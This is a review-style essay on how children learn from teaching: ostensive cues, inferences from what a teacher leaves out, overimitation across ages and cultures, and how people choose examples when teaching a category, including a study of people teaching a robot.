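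The effect of the cues also seems to depend on age and upbringing. In a study that Wang and Meltzoff cite, 5-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult communicated with them. *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* (Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which directed cues influenced imitation by children in the United States but not by Yucatec Mayan infants, whose parents seldom use such cues with them. This suggests that children learn at least part of their response to the cues from experience.

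Wang and Meltzoff tested 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou, in eastern China, where they expected teaching cues to matter little. They argue that Chinese parents traditionally teach in a more regimented way and rarely offer the smiles and shared glances that Western researchers treat as signs of teaching. With each of four objects, the experimenter performed three unnecessary acts and then one that produced a result. For example, she stroked a doorbell with a make-up brush before ringing it. Some children had already played with each object for 30 seconds. The table shows how many of the 12 unnecessary acts the children performed.

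| Group (42 children in each) | Average number of unnecessary acts |
|---|---|
| Teaching cues, no earlier play | 10.26 |
| No teaching cues, no earlier play | 9.36 |
| Teaching cues, earlier play | 8.95 |
| No teaching cues, earlier play | 8.90 |
| No demonstration | 4.71 |

Earlier play reduced copying (p = .013), while teaching cues had no significant effect (p = .175). The pattern was the same for copying the acts in the right order. Wang and Meltzoff conclude that theories about teaching cues may apply better to Western children.

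There are several reasons to be cautious here. The cues corresponded to a standardised difference of about 0.2, calculated from the significance test, but the uncertainty around that estimate leaves room for a moderate effect. Among children who had not played with the objects, those who got the cues performed almost one more act on average, and many of them were already close to the maximum. The study also had no Western comparison group.

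The version without cues may still have looked like teaching. The experimenter did not smile or make eye contact, but she sat at a small table with one child and demonstrated each object before handing it over. A 4-year-old could easily conclude that the demonstration was meant for her. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that children need the cues than against the claim that they interpret teaching differently from other actions.

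### From one block to others like it

According to the third premise, an ostensive cue should affect how widely children apply what they see. Butler and Markman (2012) tested this with a magnetic block that picked up paper clips. Some preschoolers saw the experimenter drop the block on the clips by accident, some saw her place it there on purpose, and some saw her place it there on purpose after saying "look, watch this". The clips stuck to the block in all three cases.

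The children could then explore other blocks that looked the same but were not magnetic. A child who thinks that all such blocks are magnetic should keep trying when the first few fail, while one who thinks the experimenter's block was unusual should soon give up. Four-year-olds explored more only if the experimenter had said "look, watch this". Three-year-olds explored more whenever the experimenter had acted deliberately, with or without those words.

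*Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference*, a Stanford thesis, reports six experiments with 312 preschoolers in total. Here too, children saw identical evidence about an object's function, but they generalised more or less strongly depending on how the experimenter produced it.

The 4-year-olds' behaviour fits the third premise well, but the 3-year-olds' fits less easily. If ostensive cues mark information as general from infancy, 3-year-olds should also respond to them more strongly than to an ordinary deliberate action. Butler and Markman's result suggests instead that children first distinguish deliberate actions from accidents, and only later distinguish teaching from other deliberate actions. Language may help younger children. Butler and Tomasello (2016), in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*,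 found that children of those ages combine teaching cues with what an adult says.

Children can also generalise when nobody is teaching them. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, note that in some contexts young children treat almost any confident, intentional action on a new object as the way people should use it. They suggest that children may not need teaching to draw a general conclusion, but may rely on that conclusion more when they are taught. This claim is weaker than the third premise and fits the evidence better.

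Attention could again explain the result. "Look, watch this" may make a 4-year-old notice the magnet more, and a child who finds it more exciting might try longer to reproduce the effect. Measuring what children believe about the other blocks before they touch them would be less open to this objection than measuring how long they persist.

The evidence from infants is weaker still. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) reported that 9-month-olds remembered an object's appearance after a communicative action and its location after a non-communicative one. This would make sense if communicative cues led infants to look for lasting features of a kind of object, since location is usually temporary. Silverstein and colleagues (2019) tried twice to replicate the result, the second time after consulting one of the original researchers, and failed both times. The cues did change what infants attended to.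 They looked more at the adult's face when she communicated and more at her hand when she didn't.

### What a teacher leaves out

When a demonstrator stays off blue tiles, a pragmatic learner infers that they are probably dangerous. Similarly, if an adult who knows a toy well shows a child how to make it squeak and then hands it over, the child may conclude that the toy does nothing else. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) derives this inference from Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching.

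Suppose a child knows that a toy either only squeaks or both squeaks and lights up, and thinks the two are equally likely. If someone who knows nothing about the toy happens to make it squeak, the child learns nothing about the light, because the toy would have squeaked either way.

Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to only squeak or to also light up, and a knowledgeable teacher makes it squeak. If the toy does both, a literal learner would give the truth a probability of 1/2 after seeing only the squeak, and 1 after seeing both. A teacher who chooses what to show in proportion to these probabilities shows only the squeak 1/3 of the time. If the toy only squeaks, that is all she can show. A child who sees only the squeak should therefore believe with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 3/4, that the toy does nothing else. But if something interrupts the teacher right after the squeak,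 she has no chance to show a light, and the probability stays at 1/2.

To test these predictions, Bonawitz and colleagues built a toy out of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. It squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a mirror that reversed the viewer's face. They gave it to 85 children aged 4 to 6 at a science museum, in one of four conditions:

- **Taught.** The experimenter said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and made it squeak twice.
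- **Interrupted.** She did the same, but then said she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down.
- **Accidental.** She said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and did it again.
- **No demonstration.** She only looked at the toy with the child.

She then told every child to play and "see if you can figure out how this toy works".

| Average | Taught | Interrupted | Accidental | No demonstration |
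|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Different kinds of action | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | Not applicable |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

Children in the taught group did less on every measure except playing with the squeaker. Based on the published tests, the standardised difference between them and the other children was about 0.7 for the number of different actions they tried and 0.5 for the number of functions they found. The taught children took the experimenter's silence about other functions to mean that there were none, but the experimenter had deliberately left out three.

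The interrupted group got the same ostensive cues and demonstration as the taught group, so greater attention to the squeaker can't easily explain why the taught group explored less. The cues may still have had some effect of their own, since the interrupted group spent more of their time on the squeaker than children who saw the accidental version. Bonawitz and colleagues report only a combined comparison between the taught group and the others, and a significant result there does not show that the other groups were alike.

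Their second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether the cues must be directed at the child. The experimenter taught some children directly. Others watched from about two metres away as she taught another child, taught the watching child's parent, or made the toy squeak for her own enjoyment.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
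|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson to herself | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson to another child | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson to her parent | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| An adult enjoying the toy | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

Overhearing a lesson to another child limited children's exploration much as a direct lesson did, but overhearing a lesson to a parent did not. The model predicts this if children assume that other children's knowledge is similar to their own and that adults' is not. A teacher may leave something out for an adult because the adult already knows it or wouldn't care about it. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have paid less attention when the learner was their parent, but they point out that children in both groups were equally likely to learn how to make the toy squeak.

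They conclude that direct ostensive cues are neither necessary nor sufficient for children to treat a demonstration as teaching. This counts against a version of natural pedagogy in which children rely only on these cues to recognise teaching, but it is compatible with one in which the cues are useful evidence. The overheard lesson contained many cues, though they were directed at another child. Preschoolers may also have learned to recognise teaching in ways that infants cannot.

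### Repeating the toy experiment

Shneidman and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 77 two-year-olds in the United States, using a felt toy that was easier to operate. Children spent 66 per cent of their playtime on the demonstrated beeper after a lesson, compared with 48 per cent after an interrupted lesson and 47 per cent after an accident. Here the taught and interrupted groups also differed in a direct comparison (p = .015). The children who saw no demonstration took part several years later than most of the others, so comparisons with them are less secure.

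The researchers then tested 36 children from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico and 30 from a US city, aged between 2 and about 3½. An experimenter either taught the child about the beeper or pressed it absent-mindedly while talking on the phone. On average, the Mayan children performed 4.2 kinds of action after teaching and 5.4 after the phone call, and the US children performed 2.9 and 5.5. The gap was smaller among the Mayan children, but not significantly so. Children can therefore try fewer kinds of action after being taught even where adults seldom teach them directly. Experience may still matter, because among the 17 Mayan children who were taught, the older ones concentrated much more on the beeper (r = .64), though there was no such trend in the US group.

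*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers and added a new kind of lesson. The child explored a toy until she found one of its four functions. The experimenter then took the toy away, said either "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" or just "Super", and gave it back. Other groups saw a demonstration, with or without an interruption, or played freely.

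After an ordinary lesson, children again performed fewer kinds of action and found fewer functions than those who played freely. When the adult instead commented on the child's own discovery, children spent about as much of their time on that function as after an ordinary lesson (53 per cent compared with 52), but performed more kinds of action (5.75 compared with 4.44). This fits the idea that children take a teacher's silence about other functions as evidence that there are none. An adult who commented on a discovery hadn't chosen which function the child would find, so the adult's silence gave the child little evidence about whether others existed.

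The new result is less certain than the replication. When Zsoldos and Király analysed the type of comment and the type of experience separately, they found that comments about how to play reduced the number of actions overall, with no clear sign that this effect depended on who had discovered the function. Such a dependence appeared only in the number of functions found. They also replaced 10 children in the two exploration groups who would not or could not find a function, which probably left those groups with keener explorers.

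### Judging the teacher

If a child explores a toy less after a lesson, that doesn't show exactly what she has inferred. Shneidman and colleagues point out that she may think the toy has no other functions, that its other functions are boring, or that she isn't allowed to play with it in any other way. A child who is being obedient could therefore behave the same way as one who draws conclusions from what the teacher didn't show.

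*Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) examined how children rate teachers who leave things out. Children aged 6 and 7 watched a puppet teach another puppet about a toy by demonstrating one function. For some children this was the toy's only function, and for others the toy had three more. The demonstration was identical, but children rated the teacher lower when it left out the other three functions. The standardised difference was 1.1, which is large. In a second experiment, 6-year-olds explored a new toy more widely after a lesson from a teacher who had previously left things out.

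These children understood that a true demonstration can mislead if it is incomplete. Obedience alone would not explain why they rated the teacher lower, although children in the second experiment may have explored more widely partly because they respected her instructions less.

Younger children find it harder to judge incomplete teaching. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) had children rate a teacher who demonstrated everything and one who did not, on a scale from 0 to 20. The 28 children aged 6 and 7 rated the incomplete teacher lower regardless of which teacher they saw first. The 82 children aged 4 and 5 did so only if they had seen the complete teacher first.

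Gweon and Asaba suggest that younger children have trouble thinking of what the teacher could have shown instead. They compare this with language, where many children under 6 accept the sentence "the boy ate some cookies" even if he ate them all. After seeing both teachers, 32 four-year-olds preferred the one who had shown everything. A preschooler with only one teacher can't make this comparison, so she may stop exploring after an incomplete lesson and still think the teacher did a good job.

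## Why children copy actions that do nothing

In Wang and Meltzoff's experiment, 4-year-olds stroked a doorbell with a make-up brush before ringing it, copying an action that plainly didn't help. Lyons, Young and Keil named this behaviour "overimitation" in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). *‘Over-imitation’*, a 2019 review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines it as copying actions that the learner can see are unnecessary for the result.

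Children usually don't copy a useless action if the adult treats it as an accident, so overimitation is not the same as copying by mistake. The definition also excludes copying actions whose effects are hidden. A child who copies every button press on a microwave is learning how the machine works, because he can't see which presses matter. An infant who turns on a lamp with her forehead isn't overimitating either, because the method is awkward but works.

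### An opaque box and a clear one

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) compared actions whose effects were hidden with actions that visibly did nothing. They built two boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each had a hole on top, covered by a bolt, and another at the front, covered by a door.

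A human demonstrator hit the bolt with a metal rod, pushed or dragged the bolt aside, and poked the rod into the top hole, where it struck a barrier. The demonstrator then opened the door and used the rod to pull a reward out through the front hole. Only the actions at the front helped get the reward. With the clear box, learners could see the barrier stop the rod.

The learners were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, who could win food, and 16 children aged 3 and 4 in Scotland, who could win a sticker. Half the learners started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Each watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two. They then repeated the procedure with the other box.

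In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main experiment, she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room while they tried. The table shows the median share of the learners' pokes that went into the useless top hole. A learner who poked each hole once would score 50 per cent.

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
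|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who started with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who started with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who started with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who started with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees copied the useless actions when they couldn't see what the rod did, and mostly stopped when they could. Those who started with the clear box seem to have remembered what they learned from it. Seeing inside the box made no detectable difference to the children.

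In separate tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, and avoided a rake blocked by a clear barrier. So they probably understood why the top hole was useless. Horner and Whiten cite evidence that 3- and 4-year-olds understand causes well enough to work this out too.

The groups were small, and no group tried the boxes without a demonstration, so we don't know how often children would have poked the top hole anyway. But the children nearly always moved the bolt the way the demonstrator had, whether by pushing or dragging it. Free exploration would not produce such a close match. The comparison between species is less certain, because the chimpanzees were watching a human and the children were watching a member of their own species. However, Hoehl and colleagues report that the few later studies of apes had consistent results.

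### A mistaken belief about causes

Lyons and colleagues argue that children overimitate because they think the useless actions are necessary. They propose that when an adult deliberately does something to an unfamiliar object, children automatically assume every action is part of how the object works. This assumption is often sensible, since people rarely do pointless things to a machine on purpose.

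The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment with 5-year-olds, which Hoehl and colleagues summarise. An adult performed a useless action on one container before taking a reward from another. Some children saw the two containers joined by a bridge, and others saw them with the bridge broken. Children copied the useless action when the bridge was intact, but when it was broken they performed the action no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

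The adult had acted just as deliberately in both cases, so a child who copied to please the adult or to follow a rule should have copied in both. A child with a mistaken belief about causes would copy only where the action could conceivably affect the reward. Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007) reports that the researchers also taught children to ignore an adult's unnecessary actions. The children still copied unnecessary actions when they later took a toy turtle out of a box.

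Children may be more likely to believe that a useless action does something if the same tool is also used for a useful one. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* notes that many experimenters use one tool for both, as Horner and Whiten did with their rod. A child who sees the rod retrieve a sticker may assume that it also did something useful in the top hole. Frick and colleagues found less overimitation when the two actions involved different tools.

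But children also copy actions they don't seem to think are necessary. Kenward and colleagues (2011) asked 5-year-olds why they would perform the actions they had just seen. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the children could explain the useful action well, but many said they didn't know why they would perform the useless one. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 with familiar objects that made cause and effect fairly clear. The children still overimitated a good deal, and older children did so more than younger ones. Children who copied a useless action were more likely to call it silly afterwards than those who didn't.

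If children copy useless actions because they are confused about causes, learning a shorter method first should reduce the copying. The evidence on this conflicts. Schleihauf and colleagues (2018) found that when children saw the efficient method first and then a demonstration with useless actions, they performed those actions no more often than children normally do without a demonstration. In an experiment by Speidel (2020), preschoolers first opened a puzzle box with an efficient two-step method, but added irrelevant steps after watching a four-step video. They had just opened the box without those steps, so it is hard to see how they could have thought them necessary.

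### A rule, or a wish to get along

People clink glasses before drinking, although nobody thinks it affects the wine. A child may likewise see a tap on a puzzle box as part of how people do the activity. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain that a child who believes this should expect everyone else to follow the rule and should regard leaving out the tap as a mistake.

Kenward (2012) and Keupp and colleagues (2013) tested this with puppets that left out the useless action. Children objected, and some called the puppet's behaviour incorrect. They objected more when the adult had presented the action as a convention than as a way to get a result.

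Hoehl and colleagues note that children sometimes kept protesting after the puppet had succeeded. A mistaken belief that the tap was necessary can't easily explain this, although it could explain earlier protests, since a child who held it might expect the puppet to fail. Children also gave some rules more weight than others. In a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, they copied a useless action less often when the experimenter would lose something valuable as a result.

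Children may also copy because they want to get along with the demonstrator. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes this motive as a desire to belong to a group and to act like the demonstrator. Nielsen and Blank (2011) provided some of the best evidence for it. Children watched one adult perform useless actions while opening a container and another adult open it without them. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children copied the useless actions when the adult who had performed them stayed, but not when that adult had left.

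These children knew that the container would open without the extra actions, so they had a social reason to perform them. The reason may have been affection, or they may have thought that the adult in charge of the container decided how people should open it. The wish to get along doesn't explain why children correct a puppet, unless they assume that the adult wants everyone to copy her.

Two other kinds of evidence for social motives are mixed. Some studies found less overimitation in autistic children, who may have different social motives, but others found no difference. If children copy to be close to the demonstrator, they should copy parents more than strangers. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* (Marin, Richert and Fong, 2026) reports that some studies found more copying of familiar people, while others found that children preferred to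 copy strangers or non-human demonstrators.

### A teacher who must have had a reason

A pragmatic learner assumes that a knowledgeable teacher would leave out any unnecessary step. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) tested whether preschoolers make this assumption. The experimenters used a rubbery ball and a stuffed toy that appeared to play music after certain actions, but they operated the music by remote control.

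In the first experiment, the adult told 81 children that the toy was new and she didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, such as squishing, pulling and shaking, and performed each sequence twice. There were three versions:

- **One sequence worked.** Music followed the same three actions every time, and two other sequences failed.
- **The last two actions mattered.** Music followed whenever the sequence ended with the same pair, such as a pull and then a shake, whatever came first. The two sequences without this pair failed.
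- **Everything worked.** Every sequence ended in the same action, and music always followed.

The adult then told the child to try to make the toy play music. The music always played the first time the child performed the final action, and the researchers counted only what she did up to that point.

In a second experiment, 27 other children saw the version in which the last two actions mattered. This time the adult told them she knew the toy and would show them how it worked. She performed the same actions but said "See?" after each result, instead of acting surprised or disappointed as the unsure adult had. The table shows what the 27 children in each group did.

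| What the child saw | Copied a whole sequence that worked | Only the last two actions | Only the last action | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure adult, one sequence worked | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unsure adult, last two actions mattered | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Unsure adult, everything worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Knowing teacher, last two actions mattered | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The first three rows show that children copy selectively. They were more likely to leave out the first action when the demonstrations suggested it didn't matter, although they had never seen anyone perform the shorter, two-action sequence alone. When a teacher gave the same evidence, none of the children used the shorter sequence.

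Buchsbaum and colleagues explain this with a version of Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching. The first action varied and the music still played, so that action probably didn't matter. However, the adult always used three actions. If she is only guessing, this is weak evidence about how many are needed. But suppose a teacher who knew that two were enough would add a third only half the time. Three successful three-action demonstrations would then be eight times as likely if three actions were necessary as if two were enough.

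The model predicted that children would copy the whole sequence about as often as they took a shortcut when the adult was unsure, and would copy it far more often when the adult was teaching. The researchers set the model's parameters using the first experiment, yet its predictions for the second correlated almost perfectly with what the children did (r = 0.99). This is not a demanding test, because there were so few kinds of response to compare.

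The evidence that teaching makes children copy more is also weaker than it first appears. The difference between the two adults is clear if we compare only whole sequences and shortcuts (p < .01). But the number of children who copied a whole sequence rose only from 10 to 14 out of 27, which could easily be chance (p is about .4, calculated from the published counts). The clearest change was that none of the taught children took the shortcut. Nearly half of them did something else, such as trying a new combination.

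The two adults also differed in more than one way. The unsure adult didn't know how the toy worked and invited the child to help find out, while the teacher knew and said she would show it. Children may have explored more with the unsure adult because she suggested it. Adding an adult who knows how the toy works but uses it only for her own enjoyment would help separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of teaching.

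Finally, the children couldn't see how the toy worked, so they had to infer from the pattern of results that the first action was useless. Copying it therefore isn't clearly overimitation under Hoehl and colleagues' definition. The experiment shows how children might reason about a teacher when causes are uncertain, but it doesn't explain why children poke a rod into a clear box when they can see the barrier.

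### When the demonstrator ignores the child, someone watches or time is short

The four explanations lead to different expectations about when children should overimitate. The table gives the simplest version of each.

| Why children copy | The demonstrator ignores the child | Someone watches the child's attempt | The child is in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| They think the action is necessary | Same amount of copying | Same | Same |
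| They think it is a rule | Same, if the action looks like the usual way | More, if the onlooker might object | Less, unless the rule matters more than speed |
| They want to get along with the demonstrator | Less | More, if the onlooker is the demonstrator | Less |
| They think a teacher had a reason | Less | Same | Same |

Children overimitate even when the demonstrator ignores them. In a 2014 experiment by Hoehl and colleagues, 5-year-olds copied about as often from an unfamiliar adult who never spoke to them or looked at them as from a friendly adult who taught them directly. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. An actor posing as a visitor used it as real visitors approached. Most of the children and adults who watched then copied all of the useless actions, without knowing they were in an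 experiment.

Overimitation therefore doesn't require ostensive cues, and these cues don't always increase it, as Wang and Meltzoff's results in China also suggest. Marsh and colleagues found that older children copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact. Buchsbaum and colleagues did find a difference, but their unsure adult said she didn't know what she was doing, while the zoo visitor appeared to know. This could explain the disagreement if children care more about knowledge than about eye contact, although Wood and colleagues (2012) found that 5-year-olds copied demonstrators who claimed not to know the task about as much as those who claimed to know it.

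Teaching can even reduce overimitation. In the second part of Hoehl and colleagues' 2014 experiment, another adult demonstrated the efficient method. Children who had learned the useless actions from a friendly teacher dropped those actions if the second adult also taught them directly, but kept doing them if she ignored the children. Perhaps they took her teaching to mean that the shorter method was acceptable. A robot may be less persuasive. Hu and Li (2025), cited by Marin and colleagues, found that a robot's efficient demonstration did not reduce overimitation in 5- and 6-year-olds.

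Being watched seems to matter most for actions that can't affect the reward. When 5-year-olds were alone, they seldom copied clapping or tapping a tool on the hand, but copied actions on the box itself more often. In other studies, where the experimenter stayed in the room, children did copy gestures that never touched the box. These results fit the idea that children copy plausible actions for their possible effect and implausible ones for social reasons. However, this compares separate studies, which also differed in other ways. Leaving a child alone also doesn't remove every social motive, because she may expect the adult to ask later what she did.

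Results about time pressure fit the causal explanation best, but other researchers have disputed what they mean. Lyons and colleagues report that children often kept overimitating under time pressure and despite direct warnings. In a later study, children repeatedly lost a race against an orangutan puppet because they kept performing useless actions. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought these actions were part of the game and that skipping them would be cheating.

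McGuigan and Robertson (2015) found that most children copied the unnecessary actions during the experiment but used the efficient method once the researchers said it was over. These children evidently didn't believe the extra actions were necessary. Lyons and colleagues had found that children of similar ages kept copying such actions even after being told the experiment was over, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

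None of the four explanations accounts for all these results. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that children have several motives, and that the task and the people present affect which matters most. This is the most reasonable reading, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any result fits some mixture of motives. To test it, researchers would need to predict how a change in the task should shift the mixture.

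### Different ages and societies

On versions of the clear box, children of 23 months copied almost none of the useless actions, preschoolers copied many, and adults copied nearly all of them. If overimitation came only from a poor understanding of causes, it should decrease with age instead. But in a familiar task such as making a sandwich, 5-year-olds overimitated less than 3-year-olds, perhaps because people who already know what each step is for have less reason to trust a stranger's version.

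Researchers have also found overimitation in many societies. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) observed it in Bushman children in southern Africa, and later studies found it in Aboriginal Australian, Japanese and Ni-Vanuatu children. But Berl and Hewlett (2015) found almost none in Aka children aged 4 to 7, from hunter-gatherer communities in the Central African Republic. Aka adults overimitated about as much as Western adults, and Ngandu children of the same age overimitated much more than the Aka children.

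The adults' results suggest that overimitation may appear later among the Aka rather than being absent. Hewlett and colleagues (2016) propose that egalitarian societies and particular ways of raising children may delay it. In a study by Clegg and Legare (2016), Ni-Vanuatu children copied more than US children when the experimenter presented the actions as a way to reach a goal, but both groups copied a lot when she presented them as a convention. Ni-Vanuatu parents were also more likely than US parents to regard conformity as intelligent. These findings are consistent with upbringing influencing how much children copy, but the two societies differ in many other ways.

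Some of the variation may come from the experiments. Marin and colleagues point out that most researchers use puzzle boxes and unfamiliar adult demonstrators. A box with a sticker inside may be an ordinary toy to one child and a strange object to another. Many researchers also record only whether a child copied an action, so one tap counts the same as five, and they often ignore the order of the actions. Two groups could therefore get the same score while copying differently. These differences would matter in a ritual where people must do something exactly three times.

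### Taking every step as intended

Most overimitation experiments include a step that a good teacher would leave out. A learner who assumes that every step has a purpose will do badly in such an experiment, but may do well with a skilled demonstrator who has already dropped the unnecessary steps. In most of these studies, copying the unnecessary step also takes the child only a few seconds.

Even if a learner recognises that a step was deliberate, he may not know why the demonstrator took it. Suppose a boy sees his grandmother tap a jar twice before unscrewing the lid. If the taps loosen the lid, he should tap every jar that sticks, even when he is alone. If they are a family custom, he might do it only at family meals. If they are just her habit, he can skip them. The demonstration fits all three explanations, so he may choose the wrong one without noticing, because the jar opens either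 way.

More demonstrations will help only if they vary. If a child's grandmother sometimes opens a jar without tapping it, the child can see that the taps aren't always necessary. Even then, assuming that she is teaching could mislead the child, as it may have misled children shown Buchsbaum and colleagues' musical toys. A teacher who wants to prevent this can leave out the unnecessary step and make sure the learner sees that the task still works.

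## Which examples people choose when they teach a category, and in what order

Varied demonstrations can teach more than repeated ones, and so can varied examples of a category. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 teach "even number" better than 2, 2 and 2, because a learner who saw only 2, 2 and 2 would probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2. Ho and colleagues point out that someone who drew even numbers at random from a finite list, putting each one back, would still be equally likely to draw either set.

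When people teach a category, they choose only which items to show and in what order. Researchers can often work out the best choice, so they can measure how far people fall short of it.

### The smallest set that is enough

The usual benchmark is the teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns described in 1995. It is the smallest number of labelled examples that is enough to single out even the hardest concept to teach in a given set.

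Suppose 100 objects are lined up from hardest to easiest to pick up with one hand, and a learner has to find where "graspable" begins. If the first 37 objects are not graspable, a teacher can label object 37 "no" and object 38 "yes", and only one cut-off fits both labels. If every object is graspable, one example is enough, because a "yes" for the hardest object means the rest are graspable too. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed in the worst case, so here it is 2.

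Without a teacher to choose the examples, the learner needs more of them. There are 101 possible cut-offs, and a learner who always asks about the object in the middle of the remaining range needs about seven questions. A learner who gets the objects in random order has to see both 37 and 38, which takes about 67 objects on average. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) makes the same comparison in terms of errors. A learner's error is roughly proportional to 1/*n* after *n* random examples and halves with each well-chosen question, while a teacher needs only two examples.

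To benefit from the two examples, the learner only has to discard the cut-offs that contradict them. A literal learner can do that, so the whole gain comes from the teacher's choice of examples. But the learner must already know how the objects are ordered and that a single cut-off divides them.

### Teaching a robot what it can pick up

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested whether people choose the two examples at the boundary. They gave 31 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (average age 21) photographs of 31 everyday objects. Each participant placed the photographs along a ruler by how graspable the objects were, with a building fixed at one end and a toothbrush at the other, then wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card.

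Next, they taught the category to a humanlike robot by holding up one card at a time and saying whether the object was graspable. The researchers had let them believe that the robot had already studied the order of the cards, so it would need to learn only the cut-off. The robot actually learned nothing and just followed movement in the room with its gaze. About half the participants could say whatever they liked about each object, and the rest could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". The researchers asked everyone to use as few cards as they felt necessary.

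| Strategy | What the teacher did | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Showed clear cases of both kinds, then moved towards the boundary | 14 |
| Linear | Worked along the row from one side to the other | 14 |
| Positive-only | Showed only graspable objects | 3 |
| Boundary | Started with the objects on either side of the boundary | 0 |

People used about eight cards on average, four times the minimum. The even split between the extreme and linear strategies is approximate because it depends on a simple rule. The researchers usually counted a strategy as extreme if the person's first two cards had different labels. Otherwise they counted it as linear, unless all the cards were positive. They also moved two people into the extreme group by hand.

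The choice of first card doesn't depend on this rule. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with another object. Nobody began at or near the boundary. When the researchers asked why, most said they had wanted to start with clear examples.

Khan and colleagues conclude that people follow the principle of curriculum learning, starting with easy examples and moving on to harder ones. This describes the extreme strategy well, but fewer than half of the participants used it. The researchers also show that the gap between the closest pair of cards with different labels shrank as teaching went on, but this is weak evidence for the principle because new cards can narrow the gap but never widen it. The wide gap at the start is stronger evidence.

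Three people showed the robot only graspable objects. All three were allowed to speak freely, and they explained to the robot why the objects were graspable. The researchers report that this strategy was significantly more common among people who could speak freely (p = .04). Because only three people used it, an exact test is more suitable, and it gives a p-value of about .2.

### When the learner doesn't know which feature matters

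Even if two other cards would be enough, Khan and colleagues propose that starting with a toothbrush and a building makes sense when the teacher thinks the learner might attend to the wrong feature. A toothbrush differs from a building in many ways besides graspability, such as colour, age and location.

The learner in this theory attends to one feature at a time. It picks a rule at random from all those that fit the examples so far, and keeps it until an example contradicts it. If two examples with different labels are far apart on some feature, many cut-offs on that feature fit between them. The learner's chance of picking a rule about a feature is therefore proportional to the gap between the examples on that feature.

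Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and three of them are irrelevant. Two objects chosen without regard to an irrelevant feature differ on it by 1/3 on average. If they come from opposite ends of the graspability scale, they differ by 1 on the relevant feature, which gets a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3 \times \tfrac13} = \frac12$$

If the objects come from either side of the boundary and differ in graspability by only 0.02, the share is 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or about 0.02. The learner would then almost certainly follow a feature unrelated to grasping.

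Extreme examples have the drawback of leaving the cut-off uncertain. If the true cut-off is 1/2 and the learner guesses a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, the learner will misjudge a quarter of objects on average. But a learner who follows an irrelevant feature misjudges half. Overall, the learner is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time after seeing the extreme pair and 49 per cent after seeing the boundary pair.

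Khan and colleagues prove that the best pair lies symmetrically around the cut-off, with the graspable example at

$$a = \frac{1 - c + \sqrt{c^2 + 2c}}{2}$$

and the other at 1 − *a*. Here *c* is the total gap on all the irrelevant features. When *c* is zero, both examples belong at the boundary. As *c* grows, they move towards the two ends. With three irrelevant features, *c* is 1 on average and the best positions are about 0.87 and 0.13. With nine, they are 0.94 and 0.06.

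The same theory explains why a teacher should later move inwards. An irrelevant feature can mislead the learner only while some cut-off on that feature fits all the labels so far. With two graspable objects and two others, this happens by chance one time in three, and the chance falls quickly as more examples are shown. The table gives typical values for three irrelevant features, calculated from Khan and colleagues' formulas.

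| Pair of examples | Chance that an irrelevant feature fits all the labels | Best gap in graspability between the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 1/3 | 0.46 |
| Third | 1/10 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 1/35 | 0.13 |

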